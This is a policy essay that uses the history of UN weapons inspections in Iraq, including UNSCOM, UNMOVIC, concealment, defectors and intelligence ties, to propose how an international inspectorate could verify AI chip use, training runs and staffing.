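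Checking labels on site will not be enough. In March 2026 American prosecutors alleged that three people had diverted servers to China and set up dummy machines for auditors. Inspectors should therefore switch the machines on. Recent AI chips can hold a secret key that never leaves the chip and use it to sign a random number that the inspector has just chosen, which would let the inspector distinguish a real chip from an empty case with a genuine label.

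The same method can give a rough location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip returns a signed reply to a trusted server within *t* milliseconds, it can be at most 100 × *t* kilometres from the server, because the signal has to go there and back. A reply after 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. The operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. This could show that a chip sold to a buyer in Texas was not in Shanghai, but not which building it was in or which side of a nearby border it was on.

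The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have required exporters to build some form of location check into controlled chips within six months. Nvidia opposes compulsory tracking hardware, but in December 2025 it described optional software that lets customers monitor their own chips, including their location. A smuggler would leave optional software off. Under a Council mandate, a chip's failure to respond to a location check could be treated like a missing notice in Iraq, with the chip presumed diverted until its owner produced it.

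### Computing without an import

A government could avoid import monitoring by renting chips abroad. A run of 10^25 operations needs 7 million chip-hours on H100s, which would cost roughly $14 million at $2 an hour, a common price in 2025. American export controls were written mainly for shipped goods, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. The Council could require cloud companies to report large rentals, as exporters reported shipments. A customer could still divide the work among several companies under different names, so one office would have to receive all the notices and add them up, as the joint unit in New York did.

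Chips that arrived before the mandate would not appear in any notice either. Iraq's first declaration on chemical goods had to go back to January 1988, more than three years before the ceasefire. An AI inspectorate could ask the state to declare its chip purchases since 2022 and check them against the makers' sales records. The records would be most reliable for large direct sales. Chips that had passed through several dealers might be impossible to trace on paper, so inspectors would have to find them in the state's data centers.

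A state that makes its own chips, as China already does, is harder to monitor through trade. Iraq similarly used imported machinery to make its own shells and bomb casings, but chip factories depend even more on foreign suppliers. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and each is the size of a bus and needs regular servicing. Tracking these machines and their spare parts would show whether a state could expand its production, but not how many chips it was making with the equipment it had. Inspectors would have to count the chips at the factory.

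Weights and training methods can cross a border without a shipment. The rules for Iraq covered technology as well as goods, and Iraq had to report any technology it acquired for building or running a chemical plant. But inspectors could at least look for the plant itself. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, then withdrew it in May before companies had to comply. A licence requirement might stop a company from selling its weights to a forbidden customer, but it would do little to prevent theft and would not restrict access to a model that its developer had already released for anyone to download.

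## Obstruction, concealment and how they were discovered

Inspectors knew from import notices what Iraq had bought, but Iraq could still keep them away from it. The United Nations chronology lists dozens of such incidents between 1991 and 1998. Iraq moved equipment, refused entry, made teams wait, grounded aircraft and finally stopped cooperating altogether. The Council usually responded within days, with mixed results.

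### From the trucks of 1991 to the halt of 1998

When inspectors tried to reach the trucks carrying calutrons in June 1991, Iraqi guards fired into the air, but the inspectors still got photographs. On 28 June the Council's president deplored Iraq's conduct and asked for a high-level mission to Baghdad. The mission had promises of access by 5 July, and Iraq declared its nuclear programme two days later. This quick success had a bad side effect. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) traced Iraq's secret destruction of weapons that July to the same incident. Iraqi leaders had apparently decided that they could not keep hiding everything, so they destroyed some of it without witnesses.

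Iraq's obstruction at the Ministry of Agriculture was worse. UNSCOM had reliable information that the building held archives on forbidden programmes, but Iraq refused to let inspectors in. On 6 July 1992, the Council called this refusal a "material and unacceptable breach" of resolution 687, but Iraq held out for another three weeks. The Council eventually got the inspectors into the building, but they probably never reached the archives.

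In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM from flying into the country in its own aircraft. The Council twice warned of serious consequences. The United States, Britain and France then carried out air raids, and Iraq let the flights resume on 19 January. The three countries were also responding to Iraqi incursions into the demilitarised zone on the Kuwaiti border. The flight ban did less lasting harm than the closed ministry, because the inspectors could fly as before once Iraq lifted it.

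Delay was harder to punish because Iraq could say it had let the inspectors in. In March 1996 it kept teams out of five sites for up to 17 hours. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraqi Violations of UN Resolutions since the Gulf War* (1997), inspectors who entered one site a day late reported that all the important documents were gone. The Council called the delays a clear violation and demanded immediate access, but Iraq turned more teams away in June. Ekéus then agreed to rules for sensitive sites that let Iraq hold a team at the gate, a limited form of the delay UNSCOM had been protesting.

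The last confrontation began in early August 1998. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz demanded that Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, immediately tell the Council that Iraq had no forbidden weapons left. Butler answered that he did not have the evidence to say so. On 5 August Iraq suspended cooperation, though it said monitoring could continue. In practice, monitors could no longer check undeclared sites for dual-use equipment, and Iraq blocked a team that tried on 23 September (United Nations).

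The Council unanimously condemned Iraq's decision to suspend cooperation in resolution 1194. It stopped its regular reviews of sanctions and offered Iraq a comprehensive review of its compliance if it resumed cooperation. On 31 October, Iraq halted the inspectors' monitoring as well. Butler's *The Iraq Crisis* (1998) recounts that Iraq withdrew both decisions on 14 November and promised full cooperation. American and British forces were by then preparing to attack. A month later, Butler reported that Iraq had not kept its promise, and the bombing began. IPS's *POLITICS-IRAQ* (1999) reports that Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back.

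### A divided Council

The Washington Institute wrote in October 1997 that the Council had met Iraq's challenges with "diminishing vigor". By its count, the Council had last found a "material and unacceptable breach" in June 1993, when Iraq refused to allow two cameras at its missile test stands. The Council did not use the phrase in October 1994, when Iraq posed a far more serious challenge by threatening to end cooperation and sending troops towards Kuwait. Members probably avoided the phrase because it put the ceasefire in question and some of them no longer wanted to threaten war.

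Even mild penalties became controversial. In resolution 1134 of October 1997 the Council threatened to ban some Iraqi officials from travelling abroad. Ten members voted for the resolution, but China, France, Russia, Egypt and Kenya abstained. Six days later Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave. Iraq could reasonably have concluded from the vote that three permanent members would not support serious action. The expulsion briefly reunited the Council, which imposed the travel ban unanimously in November and ended it the following May, after Butler reported better access.

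Suspending the sanctions reviews was an even weaker penalty, because the Council had kept the sanctions in place after every review since 1990.

UNSCOM wrote in April 1998 that the four-month crisis had produced virtually no progress in verifying disarmament, and that if Iraq had intended this, it had largely succeeded (United Nations). An AI developer would gain much more from four months without inspectors, since it could finish a large training run in that time. A penalty that needs a new vote will often come too late, so the Council should fix some penalties in the mandate. For example, chip deliveries could stop as soon as the chief inspector reported that a site had refused entry, and resume once the inspectors were inside. The permanent members might resist this because they would lose control over each decision.

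### Seventeen tonnes of growth media

Iraq's biological programme was smaller than its chemical and missile programmes but more covert than either, according to the United Nations' *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005). UNSCOM uncovered it largely by adding up Iraq's purchases.

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew about Iraq's biological activities and tried to draw up a material balance of equipment and growth media. The Iraq Inquiry notes that the review strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that Al-Hakam was a weapons plant. UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had imported 39 tonnes of media in 1988, but inspectors could find only 22 tonnes, which left 17 missing. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts the gap at about 20 tonnes, and Iraq later acknowledged importing more than 40 tonnes.

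Iraq said that its hospitals had used the missing growth media to diagnose patients. But the types and amounts were wrong for Iraqi hospitals and suited industrial-scale production. Iraq had been preparing this story since 1991. It had transferred leftover media, with forged import papers, to a company under the Ministry of Health. It had attributed the missing amounts to hospitals in regions where there had been riots, so that nobody could trace them. In 1992 it asked health departments to sign false receipts. Iraq later admitted that the documents it gave UNSCOM in March 1995 were "recreated".

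Iraq could forge any record it held, but not its suppliers' records. In December 1994 UNSCOM asked several governments for records of sales of biological supplies to Iraq. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reports that Israel supplied documents on sales of 10 tonnes of growth media.

The equipment at Al-Hakam did not fit Iraq's cover story that the plant made single-cell protein either. Richard Spertzel, who headed UNSCOM's biological team, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* that producers of this protein dismiss fermenters under 100,000 litres, while Iraq's held 2,000 or 5,000. UNSCOM also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis after the review, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

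On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to producing biological agents on a large scale. An UNSCOM briefing in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008) mentions an "implicit deal" behind the timing, in which Aziz would provide some facts about biological weapons if UNSCOM's June report was positive enough about missiles and chemical weapons. The missing growth media had made Iraq's denial very hard to maintain, but the hope of ending sanctions probably determined when Iraq made the admission.

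### What Hussein Kamel changed

In its next disclosure, on 4 August, Iraq still denied putting any agent into weapons. Hussein Kamel left for Jordan four days later. On 17 August Iraq declared the disclosure void and admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with agent. Ekéus did not meet Kamel until 22 August, so Iraq admitted this before Kamel had told UNSCOM anything, apparently because it feared what he would say.

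Iraq also led inspectors to Kamel's chicken farm and handed over about 150 boxes of documents, which it said he had hidden there on his own. UNSCOM had good reasons to doubt this. Officers of the Special Security Organization, one of the services that protected Saddam, had seized the farm about ten days earlier, and aerial images showed that several shipping containers had left shortly before the inspectors came. The boxes held nothing from the Ministry of Defence and nothing on production techniques. But one document showed that Kamel had not acted alone. It recorded that in April 1991 a "high-level committee" had ordered staff at Al-Atheer to hide their work on nuclear weapons and rehearse for inspections.

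Kamel told Ekéus that the weapons themselves were gone. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records him saying that "nothing remained" of the biological weapons and that Iraq had no missiles left. Asia Times (2003) quotes him as saying, "I ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons." He credited the inspectors, whom he called very effective. But he said that Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for making missiles, and that special forces were hiding two launchers.

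The transcript became public only in early 2003. When Newsweek reported on it, a CIA spokesman called the story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", according to Democracy Now!. Kamel seems to have been right about the weapons, since investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. But UNSCOM could not have taken his word for it in 1995, because he had run the programmes himself, brought no records of the destruction, and gave inconsistent answers about whether it had happened before or after inspections began. Still, his mention of the launchers was a reason to take the rest of his account seriously, since a man trying to clear Iraq would hardly have brought them up.

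Inspections and sales records did the most to expose Iraq's production of biological agents, which Iraq admitted five weeks before Kamel left. Intelligence helped, but the Israeli documents were useful because they were sales records. Kamel's defection exposed the biological weapons themselves and revealed much more about VX, missiles and the attempt to build a nuclear bomb. In June 1995 UNSCOM was considering moving its missile and chemical files into routine monitoring. Without the defection, it might have done so on the basis of false declarations.

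Sales records were also hard to get. In 1994 Iraq gave inspectors a handwritten list of the bank credits for its chemical purchases, but UNSCOM had difficulty getting supplier governments to confirm it, according to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons. In 1998 UNSCOM complained that some governments, including Council members, had left its requests unanswered for years. An AI inspectorate would avoid such waits if chipmakers reported their sales to it directly.

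### The investigation of concealment

After August 1995, UNSCOM wanted to know who had deceived it for four years and whether they were still doing so. It interviewed participants in the deception, compared their accounts with old aerial images, and from March 1996 inspected the security organisations it suspected.

One of UNSCOM's best cases concerned Major Izzadin al-Majid of the Special Republican Guard, which protected the president. In July 1991 his superiors had ordered him to hide missile production equipment at his villa near Baghdad, where it stayed until the following March. Iraq said the equipment came from ten truckloads it had taken to Al Alam, a dry riverbed, to destroy. Images from that month showed more than 100 vehicles there, and Iraq never explained the rest. In July 1998 it conceded that for the previous two years it had misled UNSCOM about the destruction of its missile-engine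 parts.

Iraq officially maintained that organised concealment had ended in 1991 and that Kamel had personally continued some of it. In March 1998 UNSCOM found Iraqi documents from 1993 about removing and safeguarding missile papers, and considered them proof of a systematic effort.

UNSCOM's main argument for the investigation was that nobody could trust the monitoring system without knowing how Iraq had got around it before. In 1993 and 1994 Iraq had secretly worked on copying missile gyroscopes, using staff and facilities that UNSCOM was monitoring. It was still buying guidance parts in 1995. Scott Ritter, an American who led many of the concealment inspections, resigned in August 1998, partly over pressure to stop them. According to Frey's summary of a talk by Ritter that year, Ritter considered the investigation the only way to find out what Iraq was still hiding.

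Iraq replied that UNSCOM was threatening the security of the state and its leadership, an excuse that was convenient but partly true. The organisations UNSCOM suspected of hiding weapons also protected Saddam. When trucks left their compounds as inspectors approached, they might have been carrying missile documents or papers on the president's movements, and an aerial photograph could not show which. UNSCOM itself called the friction "in some ways understandable". It also admitted, in the briefing published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that these inspections had been inconclusive and had caused considerable political damage.

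Later evidence gives each side some support. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, suspected that Baghdad meant to resume its biological programme. Iraq had decided in the 1990s to make its own growth media, but the team found no direct evidence that anyone had used it to produce anthrax. Saddam told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American reaction if he kept inspectors out. UNSCOM was probably right that Iraq kept hiding things after 1995, but wrong to suspect that it was hiding stocks of weapons.

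AI inspectors could easily make the same mistake. A company that removes material from an office before a visit may be hiding evidence of a forbidden training run, a trade secret or an embarrassing email. Inspectors should report the removal as a violation in its own right, but report a forbidden run only if they have other evidence of it.

### Records and insiders in AI verification

Because data can disappear much faster than Iraq's papers did, AI inspectors will depend heavily on records that the operator cannot access. These include off-site copies of job logs and the accounts of chipmakers, power companies and banks.

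Even a short gap in those records could hide a lot of activity. While blocking inspections from 3 to 22 November 1997, Iraq moved monitored equipment out of view of UNSCOM's cameras. Inspectors later found no direct evidence of forbidden use, but they could not reconstruct everything that had happened. In 19 days, 100,000 H100s could complete six training runs of 10^25 operations each. Any period with missing logs should therefore count against the operator as if the chips had run at full capacity throughout.

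Inspectors should also copy an important record as soon as they find it. On 18 July 1998, at Iraq's air force headquarters, a chief inspector found a document on the use of chemical weapons in the 1980s, and an Iraqi official took it from her. Her team's notes were enough to show that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. The Council demanded the document, but UNSCOM never got it back.

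People who have worked on a project can point inspectors to records they would not have known to ask for. MIRI suggests whistleblower programmes and interviews with insiders, arranged in advance. Some 400 people contributed to Iraq's biological programme. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would have been about 33 per cent (1 − 0.999^400). At 1 in 100 it would have been 98 per cent. These figures are too optimistic, because people in a frightened organisation do not decide independently. But a large AI project also needs hundreds of people, so making each of them slightly more willing to talk could greatly increase the chance that at least one does.

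Most whistleblower laws protect people's jobs. A 2025 California law bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires an anonymous internal channel for reports. Such protection is useful where courts are independent and the employer is a company, but it would do little for an engineer on a secret government project, who could go to prison for revealing state secrets. The Council could order governments not to punish anyone for speaking to inspectors, but a government already defying the inspectors would probably ignore that order too.

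Such an engineer would need a way to leave the country with their family and a safe place to live permanently. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and members of his clan killed him within days. If a source stays in the country, the inspectorate has to hide where its information came from. It could visit several sites at once so that the government could not tell which visit a tip had prompted. Waiting for the next routine visit would be safer for the source, but the evidence might be gone by then.

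Inspectors also have to expect false reports. At the meeting in Amman, the IAEA's Maurizio Zifferero showed Kamel a document, supposedly from the Iraqi nuclear programme, that had arrived by fax that April. Kamel said it was a forgery, and the IAEA had already concluded the same. Offering money for information would attract more false reports, so an inspectorate should pay only after it has confirmed a report. It could ask an AI engineer for details it could check against someone else's records, such as the date of a training run and the data center that hosted it.

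## Staffing, intelligence ties and independence

Governments supplied most of UNSCOM's inspectors and many of the tips and photographs that exposed Iraq's concealment. UNSCOM could not have done its work without this help. But this reliance also let Iraq call the inspectors spies, and in January 1999 American officials admitted that some of the inspectors had been spies.

### Borrowed people and aircraft

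UNSCOM received no money from the UN budget. In a 1997 interview with Arms Control Today, *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*, Rolf Ekéus said that UNSCOM had relied on governments to volunteer staff, technology and cash, and also had to pay for the IAEA's work in Iraq. He said he had spent "an inordinate amount of time" on fundraising and recruitment. From December 1996, a small part of Iraq's oil-for-food revenue covered UNSCOM's cash needs, but governments continued to lend and pay most of its staff.

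Money was only part of the reason. People who know how to build a chemical warhead mostly work for governments that have built one, so Ekéus prioritised expertise over a broad mix of nationalities. He asked China for experts, but it declined because it wanted to protect its own programmes. This caution was reasonable, since Ekéus found that specialists from different countries kept their national secrets for a month or two and then began to compare notes.

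The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) reported that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, and that they were running out of leads. The United States flew U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Iraq for UNSCOM and gave it full access to the pictures. UNSCOM set up an Information Assessment Unit to protect and analyse secret material, and Ekéus said the unit turned a "mere trickle" of intelligence into a broad stream. He thought UNSCOM had become better informed about Iraq's weapons than any single government, though it still had too few people who could interpret photographs.

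Companies that had sold equipment to Iraq were more reluctant to help. Ekéus promised to keep their names out of public view and compared himself to a journalist protecting sources. Some members of the US Congress objected, and he admitted that the policy did little to deter other suppliers.

### The expulsion of November 1997

On 29 October 1997 Tariq Aziz told the Council's president in a letter that Iraq would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM. He set a deadline for them to leave and asked UNSCOM to withdraw its "cover" for the U-2, which he called a spy plane. On 13 November, according to the United Nations chronology, Iraq ordered the Americans out immediately.

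Butler moved most of the staff to Bahrain rather than carry on with only the other nationalities, and left a skeleton crew to look after the offices and equipment. This gave Iraq more time without inspectors, but carrying on would in effect have let Iraq choose its own inspectors. All the staff returned on 21 November, after Russia negotiated an agreement. In January 1998 Iraq tried again, refusing to work with a team led by Scott Ritter because it had too many American and British members.

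An AI mandate should not let a state reject all inspectors of a given nationality, but it could let the state reject a few named people in advance, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A developer could fairly complain if one of the inspectors had worked for its main competitor the year before.

### What American officials admitted

On 6 January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to collect information on Saddam's security services, and that this had helped it target the regime in the December 1998 bombing of Iraq. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* summarises the reports.

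In the first responses to the allegations, Butler told reporters that his staff were "absolutely not" spies, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). Secretary-General Kofi Annan's spokesman said that Annan had "only rumours" and no evidence, and that overseeing UNSCOM was the Council's job (United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999)). The White House press secretary refused to discuss intelligence and would not deny that the United States had received information through UNSCOM (White House's *Press Briefing by Joe Lockhart* (1999)).

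By 8 January, American officials had confirmed the core of the story. *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, which Klevnas posted to a mailing list, reproduces the Washington Post's account from that day of how the operation grew. The services that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. In 1995 Ritter suggested that Israel lend the inspectors commercial scanners and recorders. Ekéus approved the plan in 1996, and inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding.

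The recordings included warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were on their way. The decoded text came back too late to help with that day's inspection, but UNSCOM learned from it how Iraq hid things. Time reported that the British, who had to listen to thousands of hours of conversation, found 99 per cent of it useless.

In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic devices that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. Washington gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the parts it considered relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, including material that might have helped it to destabilise Saddam's government. Officials told *Time* that some of it could have provided details on possible bombing targets, but that it had helped only moderately. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and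 Goshko, 1999) reports that officials called the information a by-product of the inspections and denied any joint effort to overthrow Saddam.

Officials acknowledged that intelligence officers had served on the teams. Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness A Bloody Media Game* quotes a New York Times report that American spies had worked undercover as inspectors. Other countries did something similar. According to Time, Russia sent a senior KGB officer.

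Ekéus said he had told Council members in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. At least some governments therefore knew about the problem two years before newspapers reported it.

### What stayed in dispute

Ritter said the United States had pushed Britain and Israel out in 1998 to get full control of the intelligence. American officials said Ekéus and Butler had feared for the lives of any inspectors caught with the scanners. Both explanations could be true. Israel had provided complete transcripts, but the NSA sent only partial ones, so UNSCOM could no longer check what it was missing. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans let them visit the NSA's headquarters and look at the raw material.

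On 2 March 1999, the Washington Post reported a more serious allegation, that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras and used them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that this operation differed from the one officials had admitted. UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it, and it had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. Annan, Butler and Ekéus all denied any knowledge of it.

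The US government never confirmed the Post's allegation. A White House spokesman would not say whether the United States had hidden anything from UNSCOM, but insisted that everything it did was meant to support the inspectors and that none of the intelligence gathered for UNSCOM had been used for "regime-change activities" (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). The Post's report relied on unnamed officials and documents, so the allegation is plausible but unproven.

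Ritter went further in a book published that year, claiming that nine CIA officers were in Iraq on an inspection team during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organised it. CBS News notes that he did not offer proof of all his claims. His own role was awkward, because the scanners had been his idea. In BuzzFlash's 2005 interview, *Scott Ritter Tells the Complete Story Why We're in Iraq*, he agreed that UNSCOM had needed intelligence agencies' help but accused the CIA of using inspections to bring about regime change.

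Butler strongly disputed Ritter's reliability, telling Scoblic in July 1999 that Ritter had described meetings that never took place (Scoblic 1999, *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*). Butler said he had approved some technical help from intelligence agencies and refused other offers, and that UNSCOM used less such help in 1998 than in the two years before. He thought someone might have added "an extra circuit" to borrowed equipment, but he could not know. He knew that some of his staff, who he said were not Americans, had been passing reports to their home governments.

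Ekéus later became more critical of Washington. In 2002, according to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*, he said the United States had wanted to learn about Iraq's security services, its conventional forces and Saddam's whereabouts. He also said crises had at times been created that could form a basis for military action. He did not make clear which of these things had happened while he was in charge.

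Even if every American denial was true, the admitted operation was damaging, because a government that was bombing Iraq and wanted its leader gone had kept intelligence collected under the UN's name. Iraq's complaint about spies was partly justified, although it does not explain the false declarations Iraq had been making since April 1991. The "by-product" defence is also partly valid, because nobody could record the weapons messages without also recording the others. But UNSCOM could have insisted on sorting the messages itself and erasing those outside its mandate.

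### One-way intelligence and a UN payroll

The panel under Celso Amorim had to repair this in March 1999, although 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. Amorim's report recommended that the UN directly employ as many inspectors as possible, limit the number of staff governments provided free, and put everyone under an enforceable contract. It also said the relationship with intelligence providers should be "one-way only", meaning that governments could give inspectors information but inspectors should not collect any for them in return.

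UNMOVIC adopted most of this. Its organisational plan, in United Nations (2000), made most of the staff UN employees, whom the Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Specialists on a reserve list would train in advance and get UN contracts when UNMOVIC called them up. UNMOVIC could use experts paid by governments only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. Only the chairman and one office would receive intelligence, and that office would share sensitive material only with people the chairman named.

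The plan also gave the chairman a College of Commissioners, a board of outside advisers that would meet at least every three months to discuss policy and review his reports to the Council. Training covered Iraqi sensitivities and how to handle confrontations as well as weapons technology. Funding came from 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil-for-food revenue. UNSCOM had also relied on such funds, but UNMOVIC, unlike UNSCOM, used them to pay its own inspectors.

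The one-way rule could never completely stop information from reaching the providers. UNMOVIC's plan let its staff ask providers for clarification and tell them what kind of information would be useful. If an inspector asks a government about a particular warehouse, the government learns that inspectors suspect the warehouse.

### What independence cost

UNMOVIC lost experience in the change. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained on government contracts had to compete for the new posts. The new commission also began with weak political support. Annan's first choice to lead it was Ekéus, whom the United States strongly backed, but the Council chose Hans Blix instead (Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities*). Butler told RFE/RL that the rejection of Ekéus was a bad sign, because the three permanent members that rejected him had also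 abstained on creating UNMOVIC. Time had predicted that a gentler successor to UNSCOM would avoid "serious inspections".

Critics also expected governments to share less intelligence with a body that gave them nothing in return. The Amorim panel thought governments would share more if they trusted the body to keep secrets. Both effects are likely, but it is hard to say which was stronger because UNMOVIC worked in Iraq for less than four months. Governments gave UNMOVIC intelligence during that time, but much of it was poor.

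UNMOVIC was not timid in practice. It supervised the destruction of the Al Samoud 2 missiles it had banned, and by late January 2003 it had about 260 staff from 60 countries in Iraq, roughly 100 of them inspectors. Its loss of experience did not lead it to miss an arsenal, but this was an easy test because there was probably none to find.

Independence did not stop the accusations either. In January 2003 Saddam said that UNMOVIC's inspectors were doing intelligence work. He had much less evidence for this by then, but that mattered mainly to the other governments that had to decide whether to believe the inspectors.

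### National or international inspectors

An AI inspectorate would face the same choice between borrowing staff and employing its own. The Alva Myrdal Centre's arms control data shows what states have usually preferred. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts the 99 compliance mechanisms in the data by who does the inspecting. In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95 per cent). In agreements among more states, an international body does the inspecting in 47 per cent of mechanisms. International bodies also carry out 9 of the 13 "challenge" verifications in the data, although they account for only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms.

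Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, partly because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Chennery and colleagues would also work towards such a body, but would start by having governments oversee their own AI companies, which is probably easier to arrange.

The data covers treaties, so it is not evidence of what works when the Council imposes inspections. It also classifies inspectors by who sends them, so UNSCOM would count as an international body even though national governments paid most of its staff, which caused much of the trouble. The Council could repeat the mistake by creating a new agency and staffing it with engineers on loan from the US government, the Chinese government or the AI companies.

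If the United States and China accepted a mandate for themselves, inspecting each other might work better than using neutral inspectors. Each would assume that the other's inspectors reported to their own government, and could prepare for it. A third country under a Council mandate could not send inspectors in return, so it would have a stronger claim to neutral ones.

### Hiring people the companies want

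Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so the best-paid inspectors would earn about a quarter as much as the lowest-paid of these engineers. Weapons inspectors usually come from fields with few private employers, whereas AI companies would keep trying to hire an AI inspectorate's best people.

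Not every inspector has to be a leading researcher. Electricians and accountants can check power meters and purchase records, and ordinary data center technicians can count chips. But a large inspectorate would also need perhaps 50 people with recent experience to judge whether training logs are genuine. At $1 million each, they would cost $50 million a year, under 2 per cent of the price of 100,000 H100s. Paying them several times as much as their director would be a harder problem for the UN than the total cost.

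A levy could cover part of the cost, as Iraqi oil revenue did. A 0.8 per cent charge on those 100,000 chips would raise about $24 million. The UN should collect the money and set the budget, so that no company or government could threaten to stop paying after a bad report.

Borrowing engineers from AI companies would be cheaper, but like UNSCOM's lent experts, they would have employers to return to. They would also compare notes, which in Iraq might have spread knowledge of how to make weapons. At an AI inspectorate, engineers from different companies could learn training methods from one another that would be worth a great deal to their employers and to their governments' military programmes. UNMOVIC's rule would suit this case, letting the inspectorate borrow someone only for a narrow task that nobody on its own staff could do, and only with the director's written approval.

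Many former employees own shares in the company they left, which creates a different conflict of interest. An inspector with $2 million in one developer's shares could gain if a report led to a rival being shut down. The inspectorate should make its staff sell such shares before they start. Staff who cannot sell because the company is private and restricts sales should not work on inspections of that company or its direct competitors.

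Limits on later employment are harder to get right. Suppose an engineer who could earn $1 million a year takes an inspection job at $130,000 a year for three years, and is then barred from working in the industry for two. With no other income during the ban, the engineer would give up about $4.6 million, so few people would take the job. The inspectorate could pay a salary during the ban, or limit the ban to companies the engineer had inspected. A narrower ban would attract more people but protect fewer secrets, because a company the engineer had not inspected could still hire them for what they had seen elsewhere.

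Short contracts make this worse by sending more people back to industry each year. The chemical weapons organisation limits its inspectors to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise as a result. An AI inspectorate should let good inspectors stay for a whole career and give them regular periods of study to keep their knowledge current.

### Who supplies the tips

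American and Chinese intelligence agencies would probably know the most about undeclared data centers. They would also be the least neutral sources, since each government has its own AI industry to protect. The one-way rule would stop them from using inspectors to collect intelligence, but they could still steer inspections by passing on accurate tips about a rival's allies and withholding information about their own.

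The inspectorate could partly correct for this by recording what prompted each visit and having a body like UNMOVIC's college review the pattern. If one government's tips led to most of the year's inspections, the director could choose more sites at random or by using data on chip sales and electricity. The inspectorate should also buy satellite images and employ enough people to read them, which UNSCOM never managed to do.

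States have sometimes agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other surveillance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such clauses in their data, along with seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral agreements. The Council could include both prohibitions in an AI mandate, so that a state would have to explain, for example, why it built a roof over its cooling equipment just before a satellite passed.

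Inspectors need to be as careful about accepting equipment as about accepting tips. A government or company may offer them its best AI model for reading records, but run it on its own servers. Those servers would receive everything the inspectors had copied, while the inspectors would see only the results. UNSCOM was likewise shown only results after the NSA took over the scanners. Inspectors should run the model on machines they own, have engineers from rival countries examine both the model and the machines, and keep the raw records themselves.

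## The 2002–2003 inspections and the disputed intelligence

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion. The American and British governments had told the public that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons, and American officials also believed it had revived its nuclear programme. In sixteen weeks the inspectors found neither the weapons nor a revived nuclear programme, but the two governments did not change their minds.

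### What the inspectors found

Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) lists 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, and 237 IAEA inspections at 148 sites. Iraq generally respected the access rights in resolution 1441. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) reported that Iraq had let almost every team in promptly and that he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where the teams were going.

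Most of the finds were old or minor. UNMOVIC found 14 empty chemical rocket warheads and a small amount of a chemical used to make mustard gas. Iraq also dug up R-400 bombs at a site where it said it had destroyed 157 of them in 1991. Together with UNSCOM's earlier digging, this accounted for 128 of the bombs, and the liquid in two of them tested positive for anthrax. This was good evidence that Iraq had destroyed biological bombs there, though it didn't show how many Iraq had made.

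The IAEA drove radiation detectors about 8,000 kilometres around Iraq and copied 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and purchasing offices, according to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). The agency also accounted for every critical machine tool that inspectors had tagged before 1998, so the tags were still useful after a four-year gap.

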